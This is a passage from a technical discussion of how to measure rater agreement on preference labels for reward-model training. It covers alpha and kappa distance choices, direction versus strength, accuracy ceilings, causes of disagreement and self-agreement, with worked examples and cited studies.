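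They propose two measures that compare the full distributions. The first uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and they recommend the distance that scores highest on it. The second, sigma, is the share of observed distances small enough that chance would produce one as small or smaller less than 5% of the time. For the simulated rankings, sigma was 1.00 with both whole-list distances and 0.62 with the top-five version.

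Sigma is easy to interpret for long lists but not for short ones, and Braylan and colleagues acknowledge that it can underestimate agreement when there are few possible labels. With nine responses and Kendall's distance, two rankings count as closer than chance if they reverse at most nine of the 36 pairs. With four responses, only identical rankings count, because two random rankings match 1 time in 24. With three, they match 1 time in 6, too often for even identical rankings to count, so sigma would be 0 even if every rater agreed (ignoring the smoothing that Braylan and colleagues apply to the chance distribution).

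Their test for choosing a distance also has a limitation for preference data. It favours whichever distance best separates observed disagreement from chance, and on the simulated rankings it scored the top-five version lowest. Braylan and colleagues expected this because it is coarser. But people may really agree less about which responses are best than about the order as a whole, as they do on Q1 and Q2. A developer who uses only the winner needs to know about that disagreement, even if another distance scores higher on the test.

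## When the ordinal distance gives a misleading answer

A single alpha for signed preference labels combines agreement on which option is better with agreement on how much better it is. A distance that seems reasonable for ordered labels can therefore hide complete disagreement about which option is better.

### A high alpha with no agreement on the winner

Suppose two raters use a four-point scale without ties, coded 1 (first much better), 2 (first slightly better), 3 (second slightly better) and 4 (second much better). On half of a large set of comparisons, both strongly prefer the same response, which is the first as often as the second. On the other half, one rater slightly prefers the first response and the other slightly prefers the second. With squared differences, the calculation is:

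1. The distance is 0 on the first half and (3 − 2)² = 1 on the second, so D_o = 0.5.
2. Each label accounts for a quarter of the ratings. Two ratings drawn at random are one step apart with probability 6/16, two steps apart with probability 4/16 and three steps apart with probability 2/16, so D_e = (6 × 1 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 9)/16 = 2.5.
3. Alpha is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.80.

Agreement on direction alone can be measured by merging labels 1 and 2 into "first" and labels 3 and 4 into "second". The raters then disagree on half of the comparisons, so D_o is 0.5. The two merged labels are equally common, so D_e is also 0.5 and alpha is 0. With the ordinal distance, alpha reaches the usual 0.800 cut-off for the same data, even though the raters choose the same winner no more often than expected by chance.

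The strong labels cause the difference. Random pairs of a 1 and a 4 account for 45% of the expected disagreement, so a one-step disagreement looks minor by comparison.

Alpha also depends on how the labels are coded. If they are −2, −1, +1 and +2, with a gap where the tie would be, the slight disagreements are two steps apart and alpha falls to 0.60. The lower value is better but doesn't solve the problem. On a scale from −3 to +3 without a zero, like the one in HelpSteer3-Preference, the same pattern with ±3 as the strong labels brings alpha back to 0.80.

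Real raters would rarely disagree on every close comparison. If they guessed independently between 2 and 3, they would agree on half of the close comparisons by chance. Squared-difference alpha would then be 0.90 and direction alpha 0.50, so the gap would still be large. Direction alpha can also hide differences between strong and slight preferences. In the original example, it is 0 because perfect agreement on the strong half and perfect disagreement on the slight half cancel out, which is a good reason to report direction agreement separately for each.

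### Two errors with the same distance

On the five-point scale, +2 and 0 are as far apart as +1 and −1, using either absolute or squared differences. Yet raters who give +2 and 0 disagree about whether one response is better, while raters who give +1 and −1 agree that one is better but disagree about which.

Suppose that in two datasets, both raters again strongly prefer the same response in half of the comparisons, with each response favoured equally often. In the other half of the first dataset, one rater strongly prefers a response and the other chooses a tie, and each response is again favoured equally often. In the other half of the second dataset, the raters slightly prefer opposite responses. Observed disagreement is 0.5 × 4 = 2 in both datasets.

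Expected disagreement is twice the average squared label, because the labels average 0. In the first dataset, three quarters of the ratings are ±2 and the rest are 0, so the average squared label is 3 and alpha is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. In the second, half of the ratings are ±2 and half are ±1, so the average squared label is 2.5 and alpha is 1 − 2/5 = 0.60. The two alphas are similar even though the share of reversals is 0% in the first dataset and 50% in the second. Observed disagreement is 2 in both datasets, so the small difference in alpha comes only from expected disagreement.

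Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer does with the labels. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model for which treating the two errors alike makes sense. It predicts a distribution for the difference between the two rewards and converts the difference into a label: a tie if it is within 0.5 of zero, a slight preference from 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference beyond that. Two raters' reward differences could therefore be as little as 1 apart whether they gave opposite slight preferences or a tie and a significant preference. The squared difference also suits a reward model trained by regression on the average label.

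A basic Bradley-Terry model uses only the winner, so +1 and −1 contradict each other as much as +2 and −2 do. A strong preference and a tie leave one clear example, because the developer usually drops the tie. Treating this disagreement as equal to the one between +1 and −1 is therefore wrong for this use. Opposite labels on a close comparison cancel out if the model is trained on both. But if the developer collects only one label per comparison, the model is trained on an arbitrary winner with the same weight as a clear one, and the noise averages out only across many similar comparisons.

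### Distances that depend on how often raters use each label

Krippendorff's rank-based distance does not assume a numerical spacing between ratings, but it can make this problem worse. No rater chose a tie in the dataset with slight reversals, so the rank-based distance treats −1 and +1 as neighbours. Alpha rises to 0.80 for that dataset and stays at 0.67 for the dataset without reversals. The dataset with reversals therefore scores higher, which is the wrong order for a developer who needs to know the winner.

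In the running data set, +2 and a tie are 5.5 ranks apart before squaring, while the opposite slight preferences −1 and +1 are 4 ranks apart. A strong preference against a tie therefore counts as a worse disagreement than a slight reversal. But −2 and a tie are only 3.5 ranks apart, so when the strong preference is for the first response, the same kind of disagreement counts as less serious than a slight reversal.

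Entering every comparison in both orders removes this asymmetry but not the dependence on label frequencies. Let t be the share of ties, s the share of "slightly better" in each direction and m the share of "much better" in each direction. As shares of all ratings, the distances before squaring are

strong preference against a tie: t/2 + s + m/2,

opposite slight preferences: t + s.

The slight reversal counts as worse only if t is greater than m. So whether a reversal counts as worse than a disagreement about strength depends on how common ties are, which has nothing to do with how serious either error is.

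Filtering out ties can change the distances considerably. Suppose 30% of labels are ties, 20% are "slightly better" in each direction and 15% are "much better" in each direction. With squared distances, a disagreement between "slightly better" labels in opposite directions counts 8.2 times as much as one between "slightly better" and "much better" in the same direction. If the developer removes the ties and recalculates the distances, the factor drops to 1.3.

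Rewording the scale has a similar effect. If "much better" becomes "clearly better" and half of the "slightly better" labels in each direction move to the outer option, leaving 10% at "slightly better", the factor falls from 8.2 to 5.2, even though raters may judge the responses exactly as before. With squared differences, the factor is always 4.

Fixed distances keep the relative penalty for two errors the same before and after filtering, but the coefficient still depends on label frequencies. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a change in frequencies can alter both the observed and the expected disagreement in quadratic weighted kappa.

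### Raters who use the scale differently

Some raters rarely say "much better" and others say it whenever they have a preference. Suppose one rater always uses −2 or +2, another always uses −1 or +1, and they choose the same winner on every comparison. The table compares this pair with the two earlier datasets on the five-point scale. The direction column keeps only the sign of each rating (−1, 0 or +1) and uses squared differences between those values.

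| Data | Reversals | Nominal | Absolute | Squared | Rank-based | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half strong preference against tie | 0% | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Half slight reversals | 50% | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Same winner, different strength | 0% | −0.33 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Absolute differences can't distinguish the last two rows, although one has reversals on half its comparisons and the other has none. The nominal and rank-based distances even give the dataset with reversals the higher value.

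Pradhan and colleagues found a similar conflict between scale use and ordering when they compared language models with human raters. Llama 2 70B had a lower alpha than Prometheus 2 8x7B (0.32 against 0.43) but a higher Spearman correlation (0.68 against 0.53). Llama's scores were further from the human scores, but they put the search results in an order closer to the human one. Llama might therefore be the better choice for ranking results, and Prometheus for rejecting every result below a fixed score.

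For scores from 1 to 4, an analyst could estimate each rater's habits and adjust for them, but sparse data usually contain too few ratings per person. With signed preferences, the tie gives every rater the same reference point, and exaggerating strength doesn't change the sign, so agreement on direction needs no adjustment. Differences in strength are still a problem if the developer gives strong preferences more weight in training. With weights proportional to the label, the first rater above would have twice as much influence as the second.

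### Quadratic weights, ties and the number of labels

Quadratic weighted kappa can also fail to reflect agreement on ties. Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, proves that it doesn't depend on how often both raters choose the middle label if the scale has an odd number of labels and at least one rater uses opposite labels equally often. In one of his examples, two raters agree on the middle label 0, 21 or 71 times and all other counts stay the same. Raw agreement rises from 45% to 68% to 84%, and linear weighted kappa rises from 0.34 to 0.48 to 0.54, but quadratic weighted kappa is 0.50 each time.

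Preference data always meet Warrens's condition once both response orders are in the file. The formula E[xy]/E[x²] from the section on pairwise comparisons shows why. A comparison that both raters call a tie adds 0 to both sums, so it can't affect their ratio. Warrens recommends linear weights for anyone who reports a single coefficient, which is sensible if the developer wants to know whether raters recognise equally good responses. If the developer discards ties before training, ignoring agreement on them does no harm.

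*Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories* (Brenner and Kliebsch, 1996) shows that quadratic weighted kappa should rise with the number of categories under a wide range of conditions, and that linear weighted kappa appears less sensitive.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose two raters' underlying preferences follow a normal distribution centred on a tie, with a correlation of 0.60. If they record only the winner, they agree on 70% of comparisons, and kappa is (2/π) × arcsin(0.60) = 0.41 with either set of weights. If the same raters record the strength of the same preferences on a very fine scale, quadratic weighted kappa approaches 0.60 and linear weighted kappa approaches 1 − √(1 − 0.60) = 0.37. Kappas for scales with five to seven labels will usually fall between these limits, so a higher quadratic kappa on a seven-point scale than on a forced choice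 isn't evidence of better raters.

Unused labels are another source of error. *Test–retest reliability of an infectious disease questionnaire and evaluation of self-assessed vulnerability* used linear weights because they increase less with the number of categories. When participants used only some of the options, the researchers also adjusted the matrix so that each pair of answers kept its original weight. The same problem can arise in preference data. In the dataset with slight reversals, nobody chose a tie, so software that numbers only the labels present would recode −2, −1, +1 and +2 as 1 to 4, raising squared-difference alpha from 0.60 to 0.80.

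### Polarised groups behind one average

Raters sometimes fall into groups with opposite preferences. One MultiPref prompt asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says that physical discipline isn't acceptable, and the other suggests some methods. Raters who disagree about what a model should refuse could well have strong, opposite preferences between these responses. Safety was a factor in 16% of the diverging MultiPref comparisons that Zhang and colleagues classified by hand.

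Labels of −2, −2, +2 and +2 average to 0, the same as four ties, so averaging hides the split between raters. If three raters prefer one response and one prefers the other, a majority vote discards the minority view.

A single alpha can also obscure systematic disagreement between groups, whatever distance it uses. Suppose four raters, two from each of two groups, make forced choices. Members of the same group always agree, and the groups take opposite sides on 25% of comparisons. On each of those comparisons, four of the six pairs of raters disagree, so D_o is 0.25 × 4/6 = 0.167 and, with balanced labels, alpha is 0.67. Alpha would be the same for four raters who share the same preferences but each make independent mistakes on 9.2% of comparisons.

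| How the four raters split | Two groups | Independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 75% | 68% |
| Three to one | 0% | 28% |
| Two to two | 25% | 4% |

An analyst can see the difference in a table of splits like this one without knowing who belongs to which group. If the groups are known, computing agreement within and between them is better, and here it is 1 within groups and 0.50 between them. With only two ratings per comparison, the splits alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because every comparison would be either unanimous or evenly divided.

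### A distance with a reversal penalty

A developer who cares about preference strength but considers reversals more serious can set the distances in the matrix to reflect this. *Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS as an assessment of the quality* (Mesa-Eguiagaray, Böhning and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from hospital research. Pairs of observers rated interactions between staff and patients on a five-point scale with two positive categories, a neutral one and two negative ones. The clinicians on the team judged that two observers disagreed completely if one rated an interaction positive and the other rated it negative, even if both labels were mild.

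Their recommended matrix therefore gives no credit when a positive label is paired with a negative one. A neutral label paired with a positive or negative one gets 0.5, and two different labels on the same side get 0.75. The corresponding distances are 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

The matrix made little difference to the result. The cross-table of 354 interactions gives a kappa of about 0.60 with this matrix, 0.59 with linear weights and 0.62 with quadratic weights. The observers put an interaction on opposite sides of neutral only 14 times (4%), so the weight on those disagreements could hardly affect kappa. Preference data can have many more reversals. Raters had opposite preferences on 19% of Dsouza and Kovatchev's direct comparisons.

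The hospital matrix treats every reversal alike. The following alternative keeps the difference between mild and strong reversals by taking the number of steps between two labels and adding 2 if they favour opposite responses:

| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| +1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +2 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

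A slight reversal now has a distance of 4, twice the distance between a strong preference and a tie. To choose the penalty, a developer can ask how many one-step disagreements about strength would be as harmful as one slight reversal. If the answer is four, the penalty is 4 − 2 = 2.

In the running data set, the coincidence matrix has four nonzero entries above the diagonal, each equal to 1. Their distances are 1 (−2 and −1), 4 (−1 and +1), 2 (0 and +2) and 1 (+1 and +2), which sum to 8. Each pair appears twice among the 11 coincidences, so D_o = 2 × 8/11 = 1.45. With both response orders entered, the label counts from −2 to +2 are 4, 6, 2, 6 and 4, and D_e is 2.53. Alpha is 1 − 1.45/2.53 = 0.42.

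Without the penalty, absolute differences give an alpha of 0.34 for the same data. Penalising reversals raises alpha here because the penalty also applies to the random pairs in D_e, and reversals are less common within comparisons than between them. In general, the penalised alpha is an average of two alphas, one for the original distance and one that counts only reversals, each weighted by its share of D_e. For the running data set, the two alphas are 0.34 and 0.58, with weights of 66% and 34%.

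On the three invented datasets in the earlier table, the new matrix gives 0.59 for strong preferences against ties, 0.27 for slight reversals and 0.64 for the raters who differ only in strength. A developer who mainly needs the right winner would want this order. The penalty is still a judgement, so the matrix belongs in the published report.

### What to report

The main distance should reflect how serious each error is. The team should choose it before labelling starts, as Van Oest (2023) advises for weights in *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*. The choice usually affects the measured agreement. He cites a comparison of 20 published tables, 19 of which had a higher kappa with quadratic weights than with linear weights.

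The team should print the coincidence matrix with the results, both before and after any filtering. *Functional Correlations in the Pursuit of Performance Assessment of Classifiers* (2019) notes that weighted kappa loses information whatever the weights, because it condenses the data into one number. With the matrix, readers can apply a different distance to the same data. A shorter table that only counts how many steps apart the labels were is not enough, because a strong preference paired with a tie and two slight preferences for opposite responses are both two steps apart. The matrix can't show how several raters split on one comparison, so data with three or more ratings per comparison also need a table of splits.

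Direction and strength should have separate agreement figures. In the running data set, using alpha's weights, both ratings favor the same response in 64% of rating pairs, they favor opposite responses in 18%, and one is a preference and the other a tie in the remaining 18%. With scores of −1, 0 and +1 and both response orders entered, direction alpha is 0.52. The earlier formula, which avoids a small-sample bias, gives 0.50. Strength can be measured using only the ratings that share a direction with another rating of the same comparison. Seven such ratings remain, on P1, P3 and P5, of which three are "much better" and four are "slightly better". Ratings of the same comparison differ in strength 4/7 of the time, the same rate as ratings paired at random, so strength alpha is 0. Seven ratings are far too few for a firm conclusion, but the combined squared-difference alpha of 0.57 does not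 reveal that agreement on strength is at chance level here.

Percentages like these are useful alongside alpha because they show how large the disagreement is without reference to chance. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* recommends reporting at least one coefficient of each kind, with confidence intervals, and the distribution of labels. It says that no guidelines exist for choosing weights, but that linear weights are easier to interpret than quadratic ones in studies of agreement.

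The team should also compute at least one other distance to show how much the conclusion depends on the main one. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* suggests reporting both linear and quadratic kappa when some disagreements matter more than others. For preference data, a direction-only distance is a more informative second choice. Linear and quadratic weights both give the same penalty when two raters slightly prefer opposite responses as when one strongly prefers a response and the other chooses a tie.

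Verbal grades can mislead when a report contains several distances, because some weighting schemes produce higher values than others from the same ratings. *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* therefore advises against using the same grades for every scheme.

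## What an agreement figure says about the reward model

Developers often treat rater agreement as a limit on a reward model's accuracy, reasoning that a model can't match people's labels more often than people match each other's. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) applies this reasoning to research reports written by language models. Three experts labelled each of 5,651 comparisons, and pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this figure as a practical upper bound on accuracy. Its model reached 65.7%, and the paper concludes that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous comparisons.

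### How accurate a reward model can be

Raters sometimes give the less popular answer, but a model can predict the more popular one every time. It can therefore agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. For a forced choice, let θ be the share of raters who prefer the second response. Two raters chosen at random agree with probability θ² + (1 − θ)². The best possible model predicts the majority preference, which matches a random rater with probability max(θ, 1 − θ). Averaging over comparisons gives

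agreement A = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²],

best accuracy = E[max(θ, 1 − θ)].

The first quantity doesn't determine the second, but it does limit it. Write m for max(θ, 1 − θ), which is between 0.5 and 1:

1. The chance that two raters agree on a comparison equals m − (1 − m)(2m − 1). The subtracted term is never negative, so this chance is never higher than m, and best accuracy is at least A. The two are equal if raters are either unanimous or evenly split on every comparison.
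2. The same chance also equals (1 + (2m − 1)²)/2, so the average of (2m − 1)² is 2A − 1. An average can't exceed the square root of the average square, so best accuracy is at most (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. It reaches this limit if m is the same for every comparison.

If raters agree 72% of the time, the best accuracy a reward model can reach is between 72% and 83%. The lower limit applies if raters always agree on 44% of comparisons and choose at random on the rest. The upper limit applies if all comparisons are equally uncertain, with 83% of raters preferring the more popular response in each. For forced choices entered in both orders, alpha equals 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate, so the limits can be written as (1 + alpha)/2 and (1 + √alpha)/2.

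These limits apply to a single rater's label. If the test label is a majority vote of three raters, the upper limit rises to 92%. For the research reports, the limits against a single label are 71% and 83%, so a model with 65.7% accuracy could be 6 or 17 points below the best possible accuracy. The agreement figure can't show that ambiguity caused most of the model's errors.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, describe the belief in a ceiling as common and use simulations to argue against it. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) provides a real example, in which four people and an automated judge scored 168 images. Quadratic weighted kappa averaged 0.531 between pairs of people and 0.556 between the judge and each person. Kappa between the judge and the human majority was 0.729, higher than between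 any two people, but this comparison favours the judge because a majority label is less noisy than one person's.

A reward model can also fall well short of the limit for reasons unrelated to disagreement. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, simulated an ideal annotator for eight prompts with eight possible responses each. The reward model still learned inaccurate scores, partly because the training data contained only two response pairs per prompt.

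### Narrowing the range

Two or three raters per comparison can't show where in the range the best accuracy lies. With three raters, 58% of comparisons are unanimous in both of the 72% examples above. Four raters can distinguish the examples, because they split two to two on 21% of comparisons if the disputed ones are coin flips and on 12% if all comparisons are equally uncertain.

*TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning, assumes that all items are equally uncertain. From 71.7% agreement on three possible labels, it calculates that a typical annotator matches the underlying truth 83.9% of the time. As a check, it predicts how often all three annotators agree, and the prediction closely matches the observed 59.0%. This doesn't confirm the assumption, because both observed figures would also occur if annotators were certain about 48% of items, evenly split between two labels on 39%,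 and choosing at random among all three on 13%. The best possible accuracy would then be only 71.7%.

The 72% figure comes from comparisons of summaries that OpenAI researchers collected. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports that taking the majority of three raters can raise agreement to 77%. If this means agreement between the majority vote and one further rater, agreement would not rise in the coin-flip case and would rise to 78% in the equal-uncertainty case. The best accuracy on these data would then be about 80% or higher.

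An estimate of the limit is too high if it comes from the same labels used for testing. If three people flip coins, the majority label matches 75% of their labels on average, although no model could correctly predict a new coin flip more than half the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation Based on Instance-Level Fano Bounds* (2026) avoids this by splitting each item's raters into two groups, estimating the limit from one group and scoring the model on the other.

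Researchers also use the term "ceiling" for how often a single rater agrees with a panel. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) collected designers' preferences between generated graphics. Its best model reached 61.1% accuracy, compared with a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1% against the panel majority. That ceiling is a useful target, but a model that had learned the panel's shared taste could exceed it.

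When a comparison has a right answer, noisy labels can make a model look worse than it is. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the unknown true labels. If raters are right 83% of the time and a model is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, the model matches a rater on about 80% of comparisons. But a reward model trained on human labels may share the raters' errors, such as favoring long answers, and then its measured accuracy can be too high.

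### Averaging several raters

A low agreement figure describes single ratings, but developers often train on an average of several. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k ratings from ρ, the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The formula follows from the earlier variance model, in which averaging k ratings divides the error variance by k. With quadratic weighted kappa as ρ, the formula raises MultiPref's 0.268 to 0.59 for the average of four raters, and HelpSteer2's 0.389 to 0.66 for the average of three. The 0.59 is the predicted agreement between the averages of two separate panels of four raters.

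Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that users of averaged labels should report this kind of figure. They define k-rater reliability as chance-corrected agreement between repeated sets of combined labels. To measure it directly, they had 13 people rate the similarity of each of 353 word pairs, then repeated the collection. Alpha between the two collections was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. Given the single-rating alpha, the formula predicts 0.946 for the averages. They recommend reporting both kinds of reliability because the single-rating figure still describes the labelling process.

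The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and make independent errors. MultiPref uses both experts and crowdworkers, which may violate this assumption. If all raters share a bias, the formula also counts that bias as reliable information about the responses.

Spearman-Brown also applies only to averages. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes, and the two examples with 72% agreement show why a simple one can't exist. In both, single ratings have a reliability of 0.44 and the average of three has a reliability of 0.70. But the majority vote of three has a reliability of 0.72 if all comparisons are equally uncertain and only 0.44 if the disputed ones are coin flips. The vote is less reliable than the average in the second case because it always produces a winner, even when an average can show a weak preference.

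### Why raters disagree

Making the averages more reliable doesn't make individual raters agree. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 comparisons on which raters diverged from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Disagreement over a single comparison can have several causes. Three of the researchers then tested the categories by labelling another 50 comparisons from each dataset.

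| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
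| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Factual errors and degenerate output | 14% | 24% |

Their conclusion that matters such as style and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements is strong evidence against treating all disagreement as carelessness. But they inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the raters. Two responses may differ visibly in length, for example, even though the raters disagreed because one of them overlooked an error. Their own agreement on the causes was moderate, with an alpha of 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. They also left out comparisons where raters gave only ties or slight preferences, where people are most likely to have no firm preference.

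### Reward models on divided comparisons

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement among raters. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on majority labels and some on every individual label, and tested them on 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset. Ideally, a model would give two responses similar scores when raters are divided about them.

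Standard reward models failed to separate comparisons that divided raters from those where raters agreed. One model, trained by regression on combined HelpSteer2 scores, put its preferred response 1.57 points ahead on average when raters agreed on a winner, and 1.34 points ahead when they significantly preferred opposite responses. The lead was 0.86 points when most raters called a tie. Training on all the individual labels made models less decisive overall, but they still failed to separate divided comparisons from agreed ones. A Bradley-Terry model could in theory learn a small lead for a 60–40 split, but it has only a few labels per comparison and must predict the split for responses it has never seen.

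The researchers also trained distributional reward models, which predict a range of possible rewards instead of one number. One version predicts a mean and a variance for each response, and another predicts how likely raters are to give each score from 1 to 5. To compare models, they used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen diverging comparison as more divisive than a randomly chosen high-agreement one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50.

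| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset. Accuracy did not fall on MultiPref, but on HelpSteer2 the model with the highest AUROC was slightly less accurate. An AUROC of 0.65 is far too low to detect disagreement reliably. Still, the table shows that two reward models can be equally accurate when only one has learned anything about where people disagree.

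### Does higher agreement make better training data?

Gooding and Mansoor tested this on the summary comparisons. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with the same spread of agreement as the full data, and one chosen at random. The reward model trained on the set that matched the full data's spread was the most accurate on 1,267 held-out comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst.

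Their explanation is that raters agree most when one summary is obviously better, so a model trained only on those cases may learn superficial differences. The results partly support this. On other summaries, the high-agreement model's scores correlated most strongly with expert ratings of factual consistency (0.75), while the model trained on the representative spread correlated most strongly with ratings of coherence (0.54) and relevance (0.74). However, the held-out comparisons were a random sample, so they resembled two of the four training sets more than the others. The poor result for low agreement is also unsurprising, because the majority label is almost arbitrary when raters split evenly.

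In a later test, the choice of training labels mattered less. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of engaging chatbots, had three annotators label each comparison. It trained reward models on unanimous comparisons only, on all the labels, or on one randomly chosen label per comparison. The three methods gave similar accuracy, but the choice of test labels made a large difference. Models trained on unanimous comparisons scored 59% to 61% on randomly chosen labels and 71% to 73% on unanimous ones. A developer who removes disputed comparisons from the test set can therefore report much higher accuracy without improving the model. The paper cautions that factual tasks may still need training labels with higher agreement.

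Other experiments favour removing doubtful labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a small language model to label preferences for training a larger one. Keeping only the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about raised the average score on the paper's main measure from 66.7% to 70.0% for one pair of models. But the small model's confidence isn't the same as agreement between people, who can be confident and still disagree.

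The effect of wrong labels also depends on the type of reward model. In simulations with 5% to 38% wrong labels, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that Bradley-Terry models did better than classifiers when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but classifiers lost less accuracy as errors increased. These simulations assume that one response is better and that some labels wrongly favor the other, so they don't cover real differences in taste.

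### Three explanations for low agreement

The first explanation for low agreement is that most people share a preference but the labels are noisy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) cleans preference data on this assumption. It keeps labels that match the predictions of two reward models and reverses those that contradict them. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. If the reversed labels had mostly reflected differences in taste, people would have been much more divided about them. The result shows that some preference labels are wrong, but not that most disagreements are errors.

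Plank (2022) argues in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* that treating label variation as noise wrongly assumes a single true answer. People can also disagree because a judgement is subjective or because several answers are plausible. The analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 supports this for many comparisons, but it doesn't show that each rater would give the same answer if asked again.

The third possibility is that some raters have no stable preference. Ghafouri and colleagues separate such cases from measurement faults and from genuine preferences. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100, they found 44 cases where the same person rated an identical prompt and response at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these to having no real view and 14 to views formed on the spot. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

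These proportions don't show how common each type is, because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings and the researchers judged the causes themselves. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, excluding the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This shows that unstable ratings can affect the result, but not that the new verdicts are better. The more consistent raters also gave higher harm ratings. The scale may explain part of this link, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

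Zhu and colleagues propose three statistics to distinguish between random ratings, weak shared preferences and incompatible tastes. The statistics measure how similar the designers' rankings are, how large the majorities are, and whether the majority preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For all nine criteria they studied, at least two of the three statistics differed from what random raters would produce. But each designer ranked each prompt's images only once, so the data can't show whether a minority preference was stable.

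### What repeated labels can show

Asking the same rater again separates stable differences from momentary ones. Let p be the probability that a particular rater chooses the second response on a given comparison. If the two answers are independent apart from this probability, then averaging over comparisons gives

self-agreement − agreement between raters = 2 × the variance of p between raters.

If raters agree with themselves no more often than with each other, the data contain no evidence of stable differences between them. A much higher rate of self-agreement means that many disagreements would persist even if every rater were perfectly careful. The table shows four situations with the same 72% agreement between raters.

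| Source of disagreement | Self-agreement | Two-to-two splits among four raters | Best accuracy, rater unknown | Best accuracy, rater known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared preferences, with random errors 17% of the time | 72% | 12% | 83% | 83% |
| No preference on 56% of comparisons | 72% | 21% | 72% | 72% |
| Fixed preferences, with a 17% minority on every comparison | 100% | 12% | 83% | 100% |
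| Fixed preferences, evenly divided on 56% of comparisons | 100% | 21% | 72% | 100% |

Self-agreement and the splits together can identify all four situations, but neither can alone. As the last column shows, a model given the user's identity can improve on the majority preference only if people have stable preferences of their own.

The earlier limits also apply to a personalised model, with self-agreement in place of agreement between raters. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which uses information about each user, was 72.8% accurate on "much better" labels. Participants' self-agreement on such labels was 74%, which puts the best possible accuracy between 74% and 85%, so the model could be close to the maximum or about 12 points below it. Both limits are uncertain because the self-agreement figure comes from only 46 repeated comparisons.

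*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found the pattern that stable differences between raters would produce, though for similarity ratings and not preferences. Alpha between raters was only 0.33 when they judged whether two responses had similar meanings and 0.37 for overall similarity, but individual raters were highly consistent when they saw the same pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Without the delay, people who remember their first answer can appear more consistent than they are, and if the order never changes, a habit of choosing the response on the left looks like a stable preference.

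Repeated labels are easier to collect from model judges than from people. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times each on the same MT-Bench comparisons, with the same prompts and settings. Alpha between a judge's own runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Alpha between different people was 0.48, so Llama's runs agreed with each other less than different people did. Haldar and Hockenmaier found no comparable data on human self-agreement in existing benchmarks, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement between people would persist if they labeled the same comparisons again.

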